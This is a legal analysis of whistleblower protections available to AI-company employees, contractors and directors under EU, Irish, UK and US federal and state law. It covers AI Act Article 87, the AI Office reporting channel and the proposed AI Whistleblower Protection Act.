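Under the directive, a whistleblower who goes to court has to show that she made a report and suffered a detriment. The judge must then presume that the two are connected, and whoever took the measure has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds". The directive sets no time limit on this presumption, while a similar one in California covers only punishment within 90 days of the report.

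Article 19 bans "any form of retaliation", including dismissal "or equivalent measures". That should cover removing a non-executive director because she reported a breach. National law must offer her full compensation and, where appropriate, temporary relief while the case continues. Whether a judge could return her to the board depends on the country.

The European directive also protects a director from liability for revealing company secrets if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. A director in Delaware owes a duty of confidentiality and has no comparable statute to rely on. The European immunity does not cover a separate crime, such as hacking into a colleague's account to get the evidence, and it does not override legal privilege. Employees cannot sign these rights away, even in an arbitration agreement.

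### How the AI Act brings AI developers within the directive

The directive covers only breaches of EU law in certain fields, such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection. Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to infringements of that act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the act as amended in July, confirms that Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments postponed many rules on high-risk AI systems but did not change that date.

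The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A researcher who finds that her employer skipped the risk assessment can report that as a breach. She may also be able to report plainly inadequate safeguards, because the act requires developers to reduce the risks they find.

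But a developer can assess a risk properly, adopt reasonable safeguards and still release a model that a cautious researcher would hold back. If the developer has broken no rule that the directive covers, a warning about that model is unprotected, however serious the danger. According to Koivula and Koch's guide for whistleblowers at AI companies, it is also unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise solely from a company's internal use of a model. The Hugging Face attack shows that those risks can be serious.

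A successful report to the European Commission could affect a release more directly than a report to California's attorney general under SB 53. The Commission can demand a developer's documents, test its model and request that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

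Member states also have to update their own laws. Germany's AI statute, published on 28 July 2026, extends the national whistleblower law to breaches of the AI Act, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). Koivula and Koch warned that other countries might be slower, and noted that in 2024 the Commission had found shortcomings in several of the national laws implementing the directive.

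### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a developer can send a report and documents in any official EU language. They can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the intended users.

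Three staff members receive reports made through the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel, according to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. They need the reporter's consent to share identifying information. AIWI gave limited advice on the channel's policies, so it is not wholly independent. It said it could not verify how well the safeguards work in practice.

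Koivula and Koch expected reports to national authorities to bring the strongest legal protection. They wrote before Article 87 applied and before the AI Office had its own reporting channel. The directive treats a report to an EU body as equivalent to one to a national authority. But a worker would bring a retaliation claim in a national court under national law, so she should check that law before choosing where to report.

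### What connection with Europe a worker needs

According to Koivula and Koch, people are protected only if EU law governs their working relationship, which it does if they work in the EU, even on a foreign contract, or work elsewhere on an EU contract. Nationality does not matter. A researcher in OpenAI's Dublin office therefore qualifies, but one in San Francisco with a Californian contract does not, even if she reports that OpenAI broke the AI Act with a model it sells in France.

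She may still use the AI Office's tool, as AIWI points out, but she would have to rely on its confidentiality. If her employer identified and dismissed her, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code probably would not help, and the federal trade secret immunity does not cover reports to foreign officials. She could reduce the risk by finding a violation of US law in the same facts, such as a false statement to investors, and also reporting that to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

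The same limit excludes most directors of American developers. Article 4 does not protect a board member of OpenAI Group, a Delaware company, merely because the company has European customers. A non-executive director of a developer's Irish subsidiary would qualify, but that board rarely decides whether to release a model.

Irish law is broader than the directive, which is important because several American developers run their European business from Dublin. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act also covers reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if no one has broken a rule. Its definition of a worker includes contractors and non-executive directors. A safety researcher in Dublin or a non-executive director of a developer's Irish subsidiary can therefore report a dangerous but lawful release. When Koivula and Koch wrote, however, Ireland had not yet named an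 authority to receive reports about AI.

### Protected disclosures in the United Kingdom

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for adopting the directive, so staff there rely on the Employment Rights Act 1996. A worker makes a protected disclosure if she gives information to a suitable recipient and reasonably believes that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include crimes, breaches of legal obligations and danger to anyone's health or safety.

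The danger can be in the future or abroad, and it need not involve a breach of law. A DeepMind evaluator who finds that a model helps beginners make a pathogen can report this under British law even if the release is lawful everywhere. She does not have to decide whether more than 50 people might die, as a researcher relying on SB 53 would.

She has to believe that someone's safety is "likely" to be endangered. In *Kraus v. Penna* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "likely" means more probable than not. That case concerned a predicted breach of a legal obligation, but the same test could be a serious obstacle to reporting a small chance of a catastrophe. She could answer that, under the statute, she need only believe that people will probably be in danger, not that they will probably be harmed. A building with faulty wiring endangers its occupants even if it will probably never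 burn down. This is a good argument, but no reported case applies it to AI.

Her report must also contain enough specific facts to be capable of showing the wrongdoing or danger, as the Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v. Wandsworth* (2018). A memo that lists the tests the model failed and attaches the results should qualify, but a bare claim that management is reckless probably would not.

An employee's dismissal is automatically unfair if her protected disclosure was the main reason for it. This is harder to prove than in California, where the report need only have contributed to the dismissal. But compensation has no upper limit, and she can ask the tribunal, within seven days of her dismissal, for a temporary order that continues her job or pay until the hearing. The act also voids any agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure, so an exit agreement like the one OpenAI used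 until 2024 could not stop her from disclosing a danger she was entitled to report.

Contractors often qualify because the act protects "workers", a wider category than employees. The term covers most people who personally perform work under a contract, unless they are in business for themselves and the company is their client. For whistleblowing, it also covers many agency workers. An employee of an independent testing firm can sue her employer for punishing her, but the act does not stop the developer from ending the firm's contract.

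### Telling people outside the company under British law

A worker can safely tell her employer or her own lawyer. If another company is responsible for the danger, she can tell that company, so a DeepMind researcher could take her concerns about a Google product to Google. She can also go to a body the government has prescribed for the subject, if she reasonably believes her information is substantially true. No British regulator has general responsibility for AI. The Health and Safety Executive may receive reports of dangers to the public from people's work, but it has far more experience with construction safety than with language models.

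British law, unlike California's, can also protect a report to a journalist or an outside evaluator. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also meet at least one further condition:

- She has already told her employer or a prescribed body substantially the same thing.
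- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells either of them.
- No prescribed body exists for the subject, and she reasonably believes that telling her employer would lead to the concealment or destruction of evidence.

She need not meet these further conditions if the problem is exceptionally serious, though the disclosure must still be reasonable. In either case, the tribunal considers whom she told. If the evaluator's manager rejects her warning about pathogens and she then shows the results to METR in confidence, her choice looks reasonable, because METR's staff can judge the results and have no reason to publish dangerous details. Giving a newspaper the full results would be much harder to defend. She could instead tell a reporter that the model failed the tests and leave out anything that would help someone make a weapon.

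### Whether a non-executive director is a "worker"

A British non-executive director normally holds office under a letter of appointment, receives a fee and must do the work herself. Those facts suggest that she has a worker's contract. The company can argue that she is an office-holder who takes no orders, and that her duties come from company law.

The courts have not settled whether a non-executive director is a worker. In *Catt v. English Table Tennis Association* (2022), the Employment Appeal Tribunal set aside a ruling that one was not and sent the issue back for a fresh decision. A director's status may therefore depend on the terms of her appointment. A director who expects disagreements over safety could ask the company to state in her appointment letter that it will treat her as a worker for whistleblowing purposes. That promise would not bind a tribunal, but it might give her a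 claim for breach of contract.

Directors could also argue for protection under human rights law. In *Gilham v. Ministry of Justice* (2019), a judge said she had suffered retaliation after complaining about cuts to the courts. She had no employment contract and was not a worker on the ordinary reading, but the UK Supreme Court extended the protection to her because excluding her would have discriminated against her in her right to free expression. A company director also holds an office, but a tribunal might treat her differently because she can negotiate her terms and the state does not appoint her.

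A director who is not a worker may still have a defence if the company sues her for breach of confidence. In *Lion Laboratories v. Evans* (1984), two former employees gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of a breath-testing machine the police used. The Court of Appeal refused to block publication because the public interest in the information outweighed the company's interest in keeping it secret. The court did not require the information to reveal misconduct. A director with test results that contradict a developer's safety claims could rely on the same reasoning, though the defence would not restore her seat on the board.

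Directors who help punish a whistleblower can be held personally liable. In *Timis v. Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal held two non-executive directors of an oil company liable for well over £1 million for their part in dismissing its chief executive after he made protected disclosures.

### A British director's duties when she disagrees

The Companies Act 2006 governs the directors of British companies, including Alphabet's British subsidiaries. Alphabet's own directors remain under Delaware law.

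Section 173 requires a director to exercise independent judgment. She may listen to the chief executive, her colleagues or the shareholder that nominated her, but she may not simply vote as they tell her. If she has read the test results and thinks a release is unsafe, she may not vote for it out of loyalty to the parent company.

Section 172 requires a director to act in the way she believes in good faith is most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members (the shareholders). She must consider the long-term consequences, the effect on the community and the environment, and the company's reputation, among other things. This gives a dissenter a stronger argument than the general rule in Delaware does, because she can tell her colleagues that they must at least consider harm to outsiders. They may still approve the release after considering it. Courts ask whether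 the directors honestly believed that they were promoting the company's success, and rarely whether they were right.

Shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority vote at a meeting. Under section 169, she may speak at the meeting and ask the company to send her written representations to the shareholders beforehand. That could put her safety concerns before every shareholder, but in a wholly owned subsidiary the only shareholder is the parent company that wants to remove her.

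### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced on 15 May 2025, would give federal job protection to people who warn of dangers from AI. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, with no requirement that they work on safety. They could report three kinds of problem:

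- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.

The second item would help an engineer who fears a disaster at a chemical plant but is not a covered employee under SB 53. The third would have covered Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo on weak security at OpenAI, though he might still have had trouble because of who received it. The bill protects reports to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

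The bill probably does not cover an outside director. She might argue that she is an independent contractor because the company pays her for work, but the bill forbids discrimination in the terms of employment or contract work, and stockholders elect her to an office.

Someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, which would follow the procedure for airline safety whistleblowers. Each side would have to prove much the same things as in Kim's case. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, the whistleblower could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury.

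The remedies are reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force an employee into arbitration first. The deadlines are less clear, because the bill allows up to six years for a court action but the airline procedure it uses allows only 90 days to complain to the Labor Department. Unless Congress clarified this, a careful employee would file within 90 days.

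### The bill's prospects, and the case for and against it

The bill has not become law. By May 2026 it had seven sponsors from both parties, but the last action BillTrack50 listed was its referral to the Senate's health and labour committee on the day it was introduced. In September the National Whistleblower Center, a campaign group, was urging Congress to pass it. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

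Grassley argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements deter AI company staff from reporting problems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that 22 organizations wrote in support of the bill. One supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement from the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025) that employees have first-hand knowledge of practices that may endanger public safety and national security. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, notes that the bill protects people who report in good faith without making them prove that anyone broke the law.

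Employers have reasonable objections. The bill defines artificial intelligence so broadly that it would cover hospitals and banks as well as developers, although it exempts common products such as word processors. A company also cannot easily predict what a jury will consider an appropriate response to a danger, and two competent researchers may disagree about whether a model needs another month of tests. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could make a report to protect herself.

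These objections are better reasons to narrow the definition than to reject the bill. US law has long protected federal civil servants who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, so judges have experience with the phrase. Under the bill, employers could still show that they dismissed someone for poor work. The bill allows reports only inside the company or to public officials, which limits the risk to trade secrets.

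The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, and the federal trade secret immunity covers only reports of a suspected violation of law. If an engineer sent secret test results to a regulator to warn of a danger that broke no law, the company could argue that the disclosure itself was unlawful. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to every report that the bill allows.

### New York and Illinois

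Employees in New York already have much of the protection the federal bill would provide. Since January 2022, section 740 of the state's Labor Law has protected employees who report, object to or refuse to take part in an activity that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". A safety researcher there can warn her supervisor that a lawful release is dangerous and refuse to work on it, whereas under California law she could lose her job for refusing.

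Section 740 covers former employees and individual contractors who have no employees. An outside director probably does not qualify, because she does not work under the company's control and direction. An employee may report to a supervisor or a public body, including any member of Congress or the state legislature, but not to the press. Before approaching a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. She can skip this step in some cases, including when she reasonably fears an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety. She has two years to sue, and can seek her job back, lost pay and, if the employer acted maliciously, punitive damages.

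New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower protection of its own, although an early draft did. It still helps whistleblowers indirectly because, like SB 53, it requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. An employee in New York who reports a departure from one will therefore be reporting a violation of law under section 740.

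The general Illinois Whistleblower Act protects employees in Illinois independently of SB 315, the state's frontier AI measure. Since January 2025 it has covered reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, as well as reports of illegal conduct. It protects reports to a government agency, a supervisor or a board member, if the company learns of them. A researcher in Chicago who reports to one outside director is therefore better protected than one in San Francisco, whose report to the same director may not qualify. Any duty that SB 315 imposes on developers will be state law once in force, so an employee could also report a breach of it under the Act. The Act's definition of employee includes some contractors but ordinarily not the director who receives the report.
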